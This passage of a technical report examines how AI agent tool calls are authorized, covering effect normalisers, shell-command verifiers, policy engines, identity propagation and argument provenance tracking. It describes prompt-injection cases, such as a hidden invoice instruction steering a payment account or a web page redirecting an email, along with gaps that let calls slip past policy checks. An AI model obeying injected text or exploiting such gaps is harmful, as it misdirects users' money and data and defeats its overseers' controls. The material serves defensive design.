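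In one case, untrusted procurement documents were meant to make the agent publish an authoritative ranking of vendors. AIRGuard blocked only an ordinary read of the vendor list. The agent then read seven other documents and never produced the ranking. This counts as a successful defence, although AIRGuard had not detected the harmful step. In another case, AIRGuard blocked a packaging script because the task's authority didn't include execution. This stopped an attack, but the same rule would also block a harmless script.

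Most of the attacks that succeeded against the two GPT models exploited the effect field's weakness. On AgentTrap, 8 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 9 against GPT-5.3-codex. In 5 of the 8 and 6 of the 9, the decisive call reached AIRGuard, but it did not detect that the call would enable the attack.

### One effect with ten fields

Zhu and Wang declare effects in advance instead of judging each one at run time. Their protocol covers five interfaces: graphical interfaces (GUIs), command lines, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), scripts and MCP tools. For each interface, a *route* leads from an entry point, such as a button or command, to the *sink*, the system that makes the change durable, which this report calls the executor. Each route has its own normaliser, but they all produce the same ten fields. The table shows their values for Maria's payment.

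| Field | Maria's payment |
|---|---|
| Principal | Maria, clerk, at her company |
| Operation | Create a payment |
| Resource | Operating account OP-01 |
| Recipient | Supplier S-0417 and the bank account on file |
| Fields (other details of the operation) | Euros; memo "March invoice 3071" |
| Quantity | 124,000 cents |
| Purpose | Settle a supplier's invoice |
| Data class | None |
| State key (the object whose current state matters) | Invoice 3071 |
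| Sink | The bank's payment service |

The data class is "None" because this payment discloses no confidential material. Zhu and Wang require all ten fields in every record, with an explicit neutral value where a field doesn't apply. If fields were optional, the engine couldn't distinguish a call that has no recipient from one whose recipient the normaliser failed to extract.

The normaliser has three possible outcomes:

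1. It accepts a complete action and returns its effect.
2. It waits for more input and returns no effect yet.
3. It rejects the action as malformed, ambiguous or unsupported.

An API call contains the whole action, so it needs only one step. The second outcome is for interfaces where the action arrives in pieces, as when an agent fills in a bank form field by field. The normaliser collects the entries and produces an effect when the agent submits the form. This works only if nothing important happens before then. If the form saves or sends each entry as the agent types it, each entry is a separate action.

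The normaliser requires a registered form handler from a GUI, a registered command with parsed options from a command line, and a named server and tool with typed arguments from MCP. It rejects unknown interfaces, and a call cannot specify its own normaliser or name a different sink. Without this last restriction, injected text could lead the model, which writes the call, to label a payment as a draft and send it to the lenient normaliser for drafts.

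Zhu and Wang find the routes by starting at the sink and working backwards to every entry point that can reach it. This is better than starting from the list of Maria's tools, which would lead to `send_payment` but could miss that the upload tool and the browser can also reach the bank's payment service. They repeat the review whenever a command, tool or sink changes, but the protocol doesn't protect any route that the review misses.

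Their reference version has 12 kinds of effect, including deleting a document, sending a message and granting access. Each is available through all five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They ran it on 1,732 generated scenarios and compared it with weaker sets of controls. A guard on the GUI alone gave the correct result in 576 scenarios (33.3%), while one shared policy on the ten-field effect did so in 1,440 (83.1%). The other 292 scenarios required further checks, such as whether anything had changed between the decision and the execution.

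The comparison shows how much a guard on one interface can miss, but not how often this happens in practice, because the percentages depend on the mix of scenarios the designers chose. The reference version receives actions already in structured form and doesn't parse free-form commands. Its code is not public.

Two calls that are each acceptable can also combine to produce a harmful effect. An agent may have permission to read a confidential price list and to write to an outside supplier, but not to send the supplier the list. Zhu and Wang attach a label to the output of every protected read. If a later message to an outsider uses that output, the system adds a "disclose data" effect, which needs its own permission. The system tracks data only through registered calls, so it would miss a price list that the agent copied through the clipboard or a screenshot. AIRGuard keeps a log for the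 same purpose and responds more strictly to sequences such as reading a secret and then contacting the network.

### When the declared effect is wrong

Zhu and Wang prove that no unauthorized effect can occur through a registered route if several assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption for the normaliser is that the declared effect matches what the sink actually does. Someone has to specify and audit this match for each kind of effect, because their method does not derive it from the sink's code.

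Two actions with the same ten fields can still do different things. For example, a bank's website might email the supplier a receipt after a payment, while its API does not. Zhu and Wang therefore treat two routes as equivalent only if their effects match and the sinks make the same security-relevant changes.

The assumption is hardest to satisfy for GUIs, where the action is a click at a position on the screen. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, report a case in UI-TARS-desktop, a program that lets a model operate a computer. A user asked it to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the text and clicked where the screenshot showed the send button, but the agent's transparent status window lay over the button and received the click. A normaliser would have recorded "send a message", even though no message was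 sent.

In this case the mistake was harmless, but a dialog box that appears at the wrong moment could receive a click meant for something else. The normaliser should identify the window and control that will receive the click, and reject the action if either isn't the expected one.

Tools can also come with a description of their own effects. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex always asks for approval when an external tool's description labels a call as destructive, even if it also labels the call as read-only. Following the stricter of two conflicting labels is sensible, but the tool's developer writes them, and this safeguard doesn't apply if the developer leaves out the destructive label.

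A company should therefore review each tool and record its effects in the company's own mapping, where the tool's author can't change them. Some effects won't be visible when the agent calls the tool. Qin and colleagues concede that AIRGuard can't enforce its policy in frameworks that hide side effects inside tool servers, unless developers change how those frameworks work.

### Defaults and omitted arguments

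A correct mapping can still produce a wrong record if the call is incomplete. Suppose Maria's company forbids supplier payments from its payroll account, and the model leaves the source account out of its call. The record has no account, so the forbid rule doesn't match and the engine permits the payment. The payment tool then uses its default account, which is the payroll account.

Many programs fill such gaps. An *adapter*, the code that converts a parsed tool call into the form the executor expects, may add defaults, replace placeholders or rewrite values. If it makes these changes after the policy check, the call that runs is different from the one the engine evaluated.

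Shao and colleagues looked for such errors in 40 open-source applications that let a model operate a web browser, desktop or phone. They screened about 2,000 issue reports, confirmed 99 defects and then searched for the same mistakes in the other applications, which gave 335 confirmed failures. Ten of the 40 applications had what they call parameter semantics errors, where a call is correctly formatted but the adapter changes what its arguments mean. In one, the model's call specified a scroll of 200 pixels and the adapter silently used 500. In another, the adapter expanded a short search query with irrelevant generated text. A third forwarded a placeholder that it should have replaced with a value.

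These are ordinary bugs, not attacks, and the study doesn't show how often they occur in payment tools. But a format check would have caught none of them, and the kind of bug that turns 200 pixels into 500 could also turn a payment of 200 euros into 500. Developers can find some of these errors before release. Shao and colleagues wrote a program that searches source code for missing checks, and in 20 further applications it found every parameter semantics error they had confirmed by hand. Across all types of defect, though, 64 of its 150 reports were false alarms.

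Anthropic documents a related limit in Claude Code's rules on individual parameters. A rule never matches a parameter that the model omits, even if the rule accepts any value. Claude Code also compares the value as the model wrote it, before any normalisation, so a rule that names a model by its short alias doesn't match the full identifier. Anthropic offers these rules only for denying a call or asking the user, because one acceptable parameter doesn't make the whole call safe. When a deny rule misses a match, it lets the call through, as the earlier table of errors showed.

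Zhu and Wang require the normaliser to fill in every default before authorization. For Maria's payment, the company's settings would supply OP-01, which the engine would then check. The normaliser should then send the account number to the payment tool explicitly, so that the tool doesn't use its own default.

The normaliser also needs to account for how each tool treats an empty value, which may mean "no limit" in one tool and "use the default" in another. It should reject unresolved placeholders and any argument it doesn't recognise, because that argument may affect the call in a way the record leaves out. If the tool's default for an authority-bearing argument is unknown, the normaliser should fail closed.

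### Arguments that are programs

All of this assumes that an argument is a value, such as a sum or an account, but some tools accept a whole program as an argument. A shell tool typically has one argument, the command, which can start several programs, change files and contact other computers. Recording the action as "run a command" and the resource as the command's text would fit any record format, but it would give the engine almost no information about what the command would do.

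Designers can compare the text with patterns, parse it into a syntax tree, replace it with restricted arguments, or refuse it.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | The command's text has a certain form | Which programs it will run |
| Syntax tree | Which programs, arguments and files the text names | Values that the shell computes at run time; what each program does |
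| Restricted arguments | Which operation runs, and on which values | Whether the operation does only what its declaration states |
| Refusal | This call has no effect | Whether the agent has another route |

**Text patterns** can recognise the usual way of writing a command, but a shell offers many ways to write the same command, and a pattern that forbids one doesn't match the others. Anthropic says that a rule denying a command "isn't a security boundary around the program" and calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile".

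A rule that permits one exact command is more dependable, but the command's text still doesn't determine its effect. For example, a command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited those files.

A parser can turn a command's text into a syntax tree, so that the engine can check each part separately. Claude Code permits a compound command only if it can permit every part, and denies it if any part matches a deny rule. It also checks the files to which a command redirects its output against the rules for editing files. This comes closer to checking the command's effect, because a harmless-looking command can overwrite an important file through a redirection.

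Codex splits fewer commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it splits only plain chains of commands made of literal words. If the text contains variables, wildcards, redirections or conditions, Codex applies its rules to the whole text as one command. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for permit rules because a rule that permits one of the inner commands no longer matches. But a rule that forbids one of them doesn't match either, so the outcome depends on how Codex handles commands that no rule covers and on its sandbox.

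A tree also can't show a value that doesn't exist until the shell runs, such as the output of another command. It shows each program's name but not what the program does, so the normaliser needs a separate list of what each program does with each option.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with a verifier that builds a syntax tree, looks up the meaning of each command, resolves file paths and compares the command with known dangerous patterns. The verifier combines the results into a risk score and sends borderline cases to a language model. It reached an F1 score of 85.64%, against 72.62% for the best fixed-rule system tested. F1 combines the share of harmful commands caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The verifier wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands and took 2.32 milliseconds on average. Without the language model, F1 was 84.99% and the average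 time was 0.34 milliseconds.

CARE is fast enough to check every command, and it rarely interferes with harmless ones. But if half of the commands in this balanced test were harmful, the figures imply that it missed about a quarter of them. On RedCodegen, another test set, the version without the language model reduced the actual harm from commands to 37.33%. With misses at that rate, CARE may be useful as an extra layer of defence, but it can't support a rule that some effect must never occur.

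**Restricted arguments.** The designer can replace the general shell with separate tools for what the agent needs, such as running the tests or listing a folder. Each tool starts one fixed program and passes the model's values to it as separate arguments, without a shell to interpret them. The program may still treat a value as one of its options, so the normaliser has to check each value against the form the program expects. The effect then follows from the choice of tool, as with `send_payment`, as long as the program does what its declaration states.

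Zhu and Wang reach the same conclusion for their protocol. It cannot assign an effect to a free-form shell program, so they advise either limiting shell access to constrained, typed operations or excluding it from the protocol's guarantees. Typed operations are less flexible than a full shell, and a coding agent often needs commands that nobody foresaw. This may be why Claude Code and Codex keep the shell and add a sandbox.

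Every parser will fail on some commands. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. CARE, Liu and colleagues' system, denies an unparseable command only if it also contains signs of high risk. Otherwise it scores the command despite not having read it properly. This lets more harmless commands run, but it doesn't fail closed, because a sign missing from CARE's list can't trigger the denial.

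SQL, the language programs use to query databases, needs the same treatment. Suppose Maria asks which of Northgate Paper's invoices are unpaid, and the agent writes a query. A parser can find the type of statement and the tables it names. But a table name may refer to a stored query that reads other tables, and a statement that looks like a read may call a function that changes data. An update can also set off further changes that don't appear in its text, and the number of rows it affects depends on what the database contains when it runs.

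For a question like Maria's, a developer can write the query in advance and leave placeholders for the supplier and payment status. The database receives the model's values separately from the query, so it treats them as data even if they contain SQL. The normaliser can then record "list invoices" as the action, with S-0417 and "unpaid" as conditions.

If a company needs free-form queries, such as for its analysts, it can run them under a database account that can read only certain tables. The engine then relies on the database to enforce that limit, and the normaliser should record which account each query uses.

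## Facts supplied from outside the model

Maria's payment call doesn't contain her identity, her role, her company, the time or the invoice's approval status. Her company's rules may depend on all of these, so the application has to attach them as runtime context.

| Fact | Where the application gets it | What could happen if the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Verified login token or session store | The agent acts as another user |
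| Tenant (the customer organisation) | The same token or session | The agent reaches another company's accounts |
| Role | The token or a staff database | A clerk gets a manager's limit |
| Approval status | The approval system's records | The agent approves its own payment |
| Time | The application's clock | A payment at night passes a rule about office hours |
| Call counts | A counter in the application | The agent never reaches a limit |
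| Destination of the data | The tool's registration | An outside service passes as an internal one |
| Data labels | The database or document store | A confidential price list passes as public |

A login token is a set of claims (statements about the user) signed by an identity provider. Anyone can write a false token, so the application must check the signature, the issuer, the expiry time and the audience (the application the token is for) before it uses any claim. A session store is the application's record of who has logged in. A tool's registration is the entry a developer makes when connecting the tool to the agent.

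The application should keep all these facts outside the conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the application may replace the older parts with a summary, which can omit or change a fact.

### The Strands mapping to Cedar

*Cedar Authorization*, from the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, documents a ready-made component that applies Cedar policies before each tool call. The component fills in the request as follows.

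| Part of the Cedar request | Filled from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user's identity | `alice@acme.com` |
| Action | The tool's name | `search` |
| Resource | A fixed value | `agent` |
| `context.input` | The model's arguments | A query for "quarterly report" |
| `context.session` | The application | Hour 14, third call, role "admin" |

To identify the principal, the developer writes a function that reads the user's ID from data the application passed in when it started the agent. If the function finds no ID, the component denies every tool call. If the developer leaves out the function, as the simplest examples in the documentation do, the component uses a default principal called "anonymous". Every user then has the same identity, and rules that permit all principals still apply. Rules that require a named user or role are safer because they deny the call. The component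 doesn't verify the ID, so the application has to verify the login token first.

The action is the tool's name, and one tool may cover several operations, as the `manage_payment` example showed. If the developer supplies the tool definitions, the Strands component checks the policies against them at start-up and rejects any action that doesn't exist. Without this check, a forbid rule with a misspelt tool name would never match.

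The two context branches separate the model's values from the application's. If the model adds an argument called `role`, that argument appears as `context.input.role` and doesn't affect a rule that reads `context.session.role`. A policy author can tell from a field's path whether to trust its value.

The component fills in two session facts automatically, the hour and the number of calls, and both are less informative than they look. The hour is a number from 0 to 23 in UTC and gives no day of the week, so a rule about office hours in Lisbon would shift by an hour in local time when the clocks change, and it couldn't exclude Sundays. The component counts calls separately for each tool, so an agent with two payment tools has two counters. It counts only successful calls. If a payment tool sends the money and then times out, it may report a failure, in which case the count won't rise.

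Whether the count includes the call under review also needs checking. In the documentation's example, a rule permits emails while the count is below five, and according to a comment, the component allows four and refuses the fifth. That is correct only if the count includes the call under review; otherwise a fifth email would go out.

Strands denies a call if the policy engine reports an error. This is stricter than Cedar itself, which ignores a policy that produces an error. A setting controls what happens when one of the developer's own functions fails. By default, Strands passes the error to the calling program, but the developer can choose "deny" or "proceed" instead. With "proceed", a tool call goes ahead even if the function that should have identified the user has crashed, so the setting is unsafe for a payment agent.

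### What a fixed resource costs

In Cedar, a resource can have attributes and belong to groups. A policy author could put account OP-01 in a group of operating accounts and permit clerks to pay from any account in it. Strands sends the same resource with every call, so the author has to write rules about the text in `context.input.source_account` instead.

That works for one tool. A second tool may name the same argument `from_account`, and a third may name it `account_id`, so each needs its own rule. If the company forbids payments from the payroll account and later adds a tool with another argument name, the forbid rule won't cover the new tool. The request also has no dedicated place for the account's owner and type, so the developer has to add them to the session branch. An auditor can't query the engine to find which users may pay from OP-01, because OP-01 never appears as a resource.

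The fixed resource's one advantage is that it works for any tool without further configuration. This suits a web search, which has no obvious object to protect. For tools that operate on accounts or files, a contributor to *Updated COAZ proposal*, a standards group's mailing list discussion, preferred to use the permissions of the system behind the tool, because most MCP tools give access to existing systems that have a permission model. The same rule about OP-01 could then apply whether Maria pays through the bank's website or her agent pays through a tool.

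### A record with no user

Agent Policy Specification's *ToolCallContext* defines another input record, with four required parts: the tool's name, the arguments, the model message that produced the call, and metadata. The metadata consists of an agent ID, a session ID and the time.

The record doesn't name a user or a tenant. A policy can distinguish one agent from another, but if Maria and her manager use the same agent, their calls differ only in the session ID. The normaliser would have to look up the session in the application's session store and add the user to the record before an engine could apply Maria's limit. Otherwise, the agent could make a call for Maria that only her manager is allowed to make, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

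The calling message also needs caution, because the model wrote it and injected text can influence it. In the specification's example, the agent asks to read a file and explains in the message that it will do so to answer the user's question. This explanation may help a person who reviews the log, but a rule that looks for a legitimate reason in the message would let the model justify its own call. Strands' names distinguish trusted from untrusted values more clearly, since "input" and "session" suggest who wrote each value. With this specification, the policy author must remember that the arguments and message come from the model and the metadata doesn't.

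### Passing the user's identity to the data

Both of these records serve a check that runs before the tool. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a design in which the systems that hold the data also receive the identity of the user the agent is working for, and enforce the limits. The example is a chat application that employees in Sales and Finance use for customer information. When an employee logs in, the identity provider adds the employee's department to the login tokens. The platform that hosts the agent verifies the token and rejects anyone outside Sales and Finance before the agent's code runs.

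To read a customer record, the agent does the following:

1. It sends the employee's signed token to AWS's credential service.
2. The service verifies the token and returns temporary credentials that carry the department as a tag. In the example they last 15 minutes.
3. The agent queries the database with these credentials.
4. AWS's access control compares the tag with the department whose records the agent requested, and refuses the query if they differ.

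The agent has no other access to the database. Injected text might cause the model to request Finance records during a Sales employee's session, but the query would fail.

Salesforce, an outside service that stores customer data, doesn't use AWS's access control, so the platform exchanges the employee's token for one that Salesforce accepts as identifying the same person. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules. AWS contrasts this with using a service account, which has broad access, so the agent has to filter the results.

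AWS's protection for documents is weaker. The agent's code filters each search by the department in the token, but AWS's access control can't check that filter, so a bug in the code could expose every document. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate document collection for each department. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* quotes AWS's claim that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". The claim is sound for the database and Salesforce, but for documents it depends on the agent's code being correct.

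The design limits which records an agent can reach, but not what it does with them. In a Sales session, a manipulated agent could still read every Sales contract and send the contracts elsewhere if it had a tool for sending them. Similarly, a token in Maria's name would stop her agent from using an account she isn't allowed to use, but a rule about payees would still need a record that contains the payee.

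A service may also need to distinguish a person's requests from an agent's. According to AWS, a company that runs its own MCP servers has to add a tag to the credentials to make this distinction. A rule could then let Maria delete a supplier herself but refuse the same request from her agent.

### Identifiers as claims

The model has to name the source account, because the choice of account is part of the request, but the identifier is only a claim about which object the call concerns. The normaliser can look up the owner, type and confidentiality label of whatever object the model names. If the model names the wrong account, the lookup returns that account's true owner, and the engine can refuse the call for that reason. This protection is lost if the normaliser also accepts an owner or label from the model.

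*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tested such lookups on ordinary web applications. The program sits in front of an application with missing or faulty access checks and reconstructs the facts those checks should have used. It identifies the caller from the login token or the session store, and finds an object's owner by following the links between tables in the application's database. In Ndebugre's example, a logged-in user requests a book by title from an application that would return it to anyone. BACGuard finds that the book belongs to another user, Alice, and refuses the request. It ignores any claim of ownership in the request itself.

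The lookup must be for the same object the application will use. Ndebugre tried 22 ways to evade BACGuard, and two succeeded. One added repeated slashes to the path, and the other repeated a parameter, which BACGuard and the application interpreted differently. Ndebugre then made BACGuard canonicalise paths and reject requests that repeat a parameter relevant to authorization. In a later test, none of 180 attempts across six applications succeeded. Tool calls need the same rule because a JSON object can repeat a name, and parsers differ in which value they keep.

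On VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable test application, BACGuard blocked all 150 attacks and none of 810 harmless requests. A web firewall that looks for suspicious patterns blocked 40% of the attacks and 25% of the harmless requests. The 150 attacks were five scenarios, each repeated 30 times, so the result is better evidence of consistency than of broad coverage. In one of the five, the application leaked another user's data in its response. Facts about the request could not reveal the leak, and BACGuard used a language model to inspect the response.

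For the other scenarios, Ndebugre gave the same reconstructed facts to Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, and it blocked the same attacks. This is the most direct evidence so far that the normaliser's work, not the choice of engine, determines the outcome, although the tests used web requests rather than tool calls.

Knowing who owns an object is often not enough to decide who may use it. Ndebugre constructed cases in which users shared objects, and an owner-only rule blocked three of five legitimate requests. When BACGuard also read the tables that record sharing, it blocked none. Similarly, OP-01 belongs to Maria's company, not to Maria, so the normaliser needs a list of who may pay from it.

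Two of BACGuard's defaults are unsuitable for an agent. When the relationship between user and object is unclear, BACGuard can leave the decision to the application or to further review. A payment tool may have no checks of its own, so the normaliser should deny such calls. BACGuard's purely rule-based mode also lets requests through if it doesn't recognise the path, though operators can reverse this default.

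### Destination and purpose

Some rules depend on where data is going and why. A company may use a customer's income for a financing decision but not for marketing, even if the agent can see the income in both cases. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a monitor for such rules. It takes the destination and the tenant from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task. Each protected piece of data carries its source and its permitted uses. The monitor ignores any different destination in the model's output, and any claim there that a regulator requires the data.

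The monitor searches the arguments for protected values and for values that registered rules derive from them. For example, if the application assigns customers with an income of $175,000 to a "premium" tier that only financing may use, the monitor would block a marketing call that contains "premium", even when the call doesn't include the income.

Dong and colleagues checked the monitor on 12 synthetic sessions. It blocked all 12 calls that copied profile data without permission. In a second check, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and ran all three authorized ones, and no prohibited value reached the destination. The researchers replayed prepared calls against a local stand-in for the tool and assumed that every piece of data had complete labels. The results therefore show that the code works as designed, but not how much protection the monitor would give in daily use. The monitor can't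 recognise a protected value that the model has paraphrased, such as an income described as "well into six figures".

The purpose is easy to establish if Maria starts the task by pressing a "Pay invoice" button. If she types a request in her own words, code or a second model has to infer the purpose, and the application can't treat it as certain.

### AuthZEN and transaction tokens

Each of these designs has its own record format, which makes it harder to use one policy engine for all of them. The AuthZEN working group at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, standardises requests to policy engines. Jordan (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, announced in January that the foundation's members had approved the group's main standard. The standard's requests have the same four parts as Cedar's, except that the principal is called the subject.

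A developer still has to fill those fields from a tool call. The draft *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) adds a mapping to each tool's definition. The mapping specifies the argument or login-token claim that fills each field. If the mapping refers to a missing value, the gateway must not run the tool. Part of the subject must come from the token, and for autonomous agents the context must include the agent's identity.

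The draft's money-transfer example uses the source account as the resource, which is more useful than a fixed value. However, the account comes from the model's arguments, and a mapping can use only those arguments and the token. The mapping can't look up who owns the account, so the policy engine or a component behind it must do that.

The example also classifies a transfer as "domestic" if the currency argument is USD and "international" otherwise. A dollar payment to a foreign account would count as domestic, and the model could avoid a rule about international transfers by entering USD as the currency. The country should come from the bank's data on the receiving account.

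*Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced two drafts on 31 July. One extends the mapping to any protocol, and the other applies it to MCP with a default mapping for each MCP method. Both still need two rounds of approval before they become final, so details may change.

Another AuthZEN draft, *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), lets an application request approval after the engine has denied a call. The denial remains in force until the engine evaluates the request again. If Maria's invoice were for €3,000, her manager could approve it in the approval system, and the engine would take the new status into account. The model doesn't have to relay the approval, so it can't invent one.

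A payment tool may call several internal services, which also need to know who is behind the request. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries the user's identity, the calling program's identity and the authorization context from one service to the next within a trusted domain. It builds on OAuth, the common protocol for giving an application limited access on a user's behalf. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has reached consensus on the proposal. The version published on 30 July 2026 is due to go to the IETF's steering group in December.

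The extension for agents, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), is less advanced. It is an individual proposal that no working group has adopted, and the current version expires on 23 November 2026. It records the user in one claim and the agent that obtained the original access token in another, and neither claim changes during the transaction. A third claim tracks which agent is now acting and how many times agents have handed over the task.

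If an agent runs on its own schedule with no user involved, the user claim contains the agent's own identity. A rule that permits any authenticated subject would also permit an agent that isn't acting for anyone, so policy authors need to check whether the subject is a user or an agent.

### When trusted facts are wrong or missing

The normaliser should keep the model's arguments and the session data in separate branches, or copy each fact from one fixed source. If it merges them into one record and adds the arguments last, a `role` supplied by the model replaces the session's. Adding the session data last prevents this only if the session has a role, because otherwise the model's value remains.

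Mappings can cause the same error less visibly. The February AuthZEN draft requires at least one field of the subject to come from the token. A mapping could meet that requirement by taking the subject's type from the token, yet still let the model determine the user by taking the user ID from the model's arguments. A company should require the ID itself to come from the token.

A signature on a token proves who issued the facts, but not that the issuer got them from a reliable source. In AWS's example, the identity provider copies the department from the employee's profile. If employees could edit that field, anyone in Sales could change it to Finance and receive a validly signed token. Document labels have a similar weakness. AWS reads each document's department from a file stored next to it, so anyone who can upload such a file can choose the label.

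The company should therefore control changes to every attribute that its policies use, not only to the supplier register. If the agent can edit the register, injected text could make it add a fraudster as a supplier and then pay that supplier. The policy would check the payment against an entry that the agent itself had added to the company's database. An agent should either have no write access to the attributes that determine its permissions or need a person's approval for each change.

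Facts can also be out of date. A role in a login token was correct when the user logged in but may have changed since. In AWS's design, the temporary credentials expire after 15 minutes, but the agent can use the same login token to get new ones while that token is valid, and they will carry the same department. BACGuard keeps a short-lived copy of the application's data and refreshes it if a new object is missing, but when someone stops sharing an existing object, the old permission could persist until the copy expires.

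It makes more sense to set a maximum age for each kind of fact than to look up every fact afresh for each call, which would keep facts current but slow the calls down. A permanent user ID doesn't need refreshing, and a department may be acceptable for some minutes, but the normaliser should read an approval or a payment right immediately before the check. If the staff database is down and the last known role is too old, the normaliser should fail closed.

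A missing attribute can also keep a forbid rule from matching, as the omitted source account did. In an example from the Strands Agents documentation, a rule that forbids deploying software to "production" doesn't match if the environment is missing or written as "prod". The documentation recommends permitting only "staging" and "dev", so that the policy denies anything else.

The documentation's code also replaces a missing environment with "unknown" and a missing role with "none". These replacements are safe only if the policy denies anything it doesn't explicitly permit. Under a rule that admits everyone except contractors, a contractor whose role is missing would get in as "none". The AuthZEN draft's approach of stopping the call is safer for any fact that a forbid rule uses. Even with that approach, the mapping example in the July announcement marks the agent's identity as optional,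 so a rule against one particular agent may fail to match if the token doesn't identify it.

### The source account in Maria's payment

The model wrote "main" as the source account. The normaliser takes Maria's user ID and company from her verified login session, searches only that company's account list, and finds one account with that name. It then collects the facts the engine needs.

| Fact | Value | Source |
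|---|---|---|
| Name in the call | "main" | The model |
| Tenant | Maria's company | Her login session |
| Resource | OP-01 | The company's account list |
| Account type | Operating | The company's account list |
| Currency | Euro | The company's account list |
| Maria may pay from this account | Yes | The list of authorized payers, read at the time of the call |

The engine uses every row except the first. If the model had written "payroll", the lookup would have returned the payroll account and its type, and the engine would have refused the call under the rule that clerks pay from the operating account. The lookup searches only Maria's company, so an account number that belongs to another company returns nothing and the normaliser fails closed. If the model adds an argument stating that the payroll account is an operating account, the normaliser rejects the call because the payment tool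 has no such argument.

The lookup also limits the damage from some changes made elsewhere. If a colleague renames the accounts so that "main" refers to payroll, the engine receives the type "payroll" and refuses the request. If Maria lost her payment rights this morning, her login token may still list her as a clerk, but she is no longer on the list of authorized payers.

But suppose the company has a second operating account, OP-02, where it keeps customers' deposits, and Maria is allowed to pay from either. The invoice contains a hidden instruction for the model to use OP-02. That account exists, belongs to the right company and has the right type, so the engine permits the payment even though Maria never mentioned OP-02.

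## Recording where each argument came from

OP-02 passed because the facts in the record described only the account, not that the agent chose it based on a stranger's invoice. The normaliser can record this as a *provenance label*, which identifies the source of an argument's value, such as the user's request, a named tool or an outside document. The engine can then apply rules about origin, for instance that an outside document may not determine which account a payment comes from.

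AIRGuard's influencing resource is this kind of label, but it covers the whole call, and different arguments in the same call often need different rules.

### Authority and content

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to supply the body of the email, but it must not supply the recipient. If the agent follows an instruction injected into the page to send the summary elsewhere, both the body and the recipient come from the page.

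A monitor that gives the whole call one label can't distinguish the two cases, because the page influenced the call in both. It must either block both and lose the harmless summary, or allow both and let the page redirect the email. Fan and colleagues prove that any monitor with a single trust setting per tool makes at least one of these errors.

The recipient is an authority-bearing argument, and the body is a *content argument*, which carries material but doesn't determine where it goes. An argument's name doesn't always show which kind it is. A `query` is usually content in a search tool, but in a database tool it may be a command that changes data. Each tool therefore needs its own list of argument roles.

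### Tags and contracts in PACT

PACT, the monitor that Fan and colleagues built, attaches a tag to every value the agent handles. The tag lists the sources that contributed to the value, its trust level, and its *obligations*, which are checks that are still outstanding. PACT has four trust levels, from highest to lowest:

- *Trusted* is for constants that the agent's own framework generates.
- *User* is for what the user typed.
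- *Tool output* is for structured results from internal tools.
- *External* is for web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services.

When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags. If *O* is the set of sources, *t* the trust level and *B* the set of obligations, then

*merge((O₁, t₁, B₁), (O₂, t₂, B₂)) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(t₁, t₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)*.

When two values are combined, the result keeps the sources and obligations of both and takes the lower of their trust levels, so ordinary processing can never raise a value's trust. For example, the memo "March invoice 3071" combines Maria's words with a number from the email, so its trust level is external.

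Each tool has a *contract* that gives every argument one of PACT's six roles, a minimum trust level, a list of forbidden sources and any obligations. The contract also sets the tags for the tool's results.

| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | User |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | User or trusted, depending on the tool |
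| Credential | Password, access key | Trusted |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | May accept external |
| Selector | Identifier, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Flags such as "overwrite" | A conservative default |

Just before a tool runs, PACT compares each argument's tag with the contract. The call goes ahead only if every value has enough trust, no forbidden source and no outstanding obligation.

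In Maria's payment, the supplier's name came from her request, so it is trusted enough to be a target. The bank account number printed on the invoice is also a target, but its trust level is external, so PACT blocks the call. The memo counts as content and would pass. Fan and colleagues' list of typical targets includes accounts but not amounts, so the company would have to decide which role to give the amount.

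The bank account on file would fail too, because the supplier register is an internal tool and its results are trusted less than the user's words. PACT's most detailed contracts allow a procedure that the company trusts to issue a certificate that clears one failed check for one value. The certificate applies only in specified roles and up to a maximum trust level, and the value keeps its original sources. Looking up the supplier Maria named in the register could be such a procedure.

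### What the PACT experiments measured

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule alone by giving PACT the correct tags. PACT decided all 17 scenarios correctly, nine harmless and eight with attacks. They also reimplemented the decision rules of two earlier systems, which they class as judging whole calls. The rule from FIDES, which labels data by how far to trust it, blocked three harmless calls and missed five attacks. The rule from CaMeL, which has the model write a program and tracks each value as the program runs, stopped every attack but blocked six of the nine harmless calls.

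These results support the case for judging arguments separately. But in practice nobody supplies correct tags, so the researchers also ran PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. There PACT drafted the contracts for 74 tools automatically and inferred each value's origin in stages:

1. It looks for an exact match in the user's input or the trusted constants.
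2. It looks for an exact match in the results of earlier tool calls.
3. It checks whether the value is a simple transformation of a known source.
4. If the origin is still unclear, it gives an authority-bearing argument low trust and asks a language model about any other argument.

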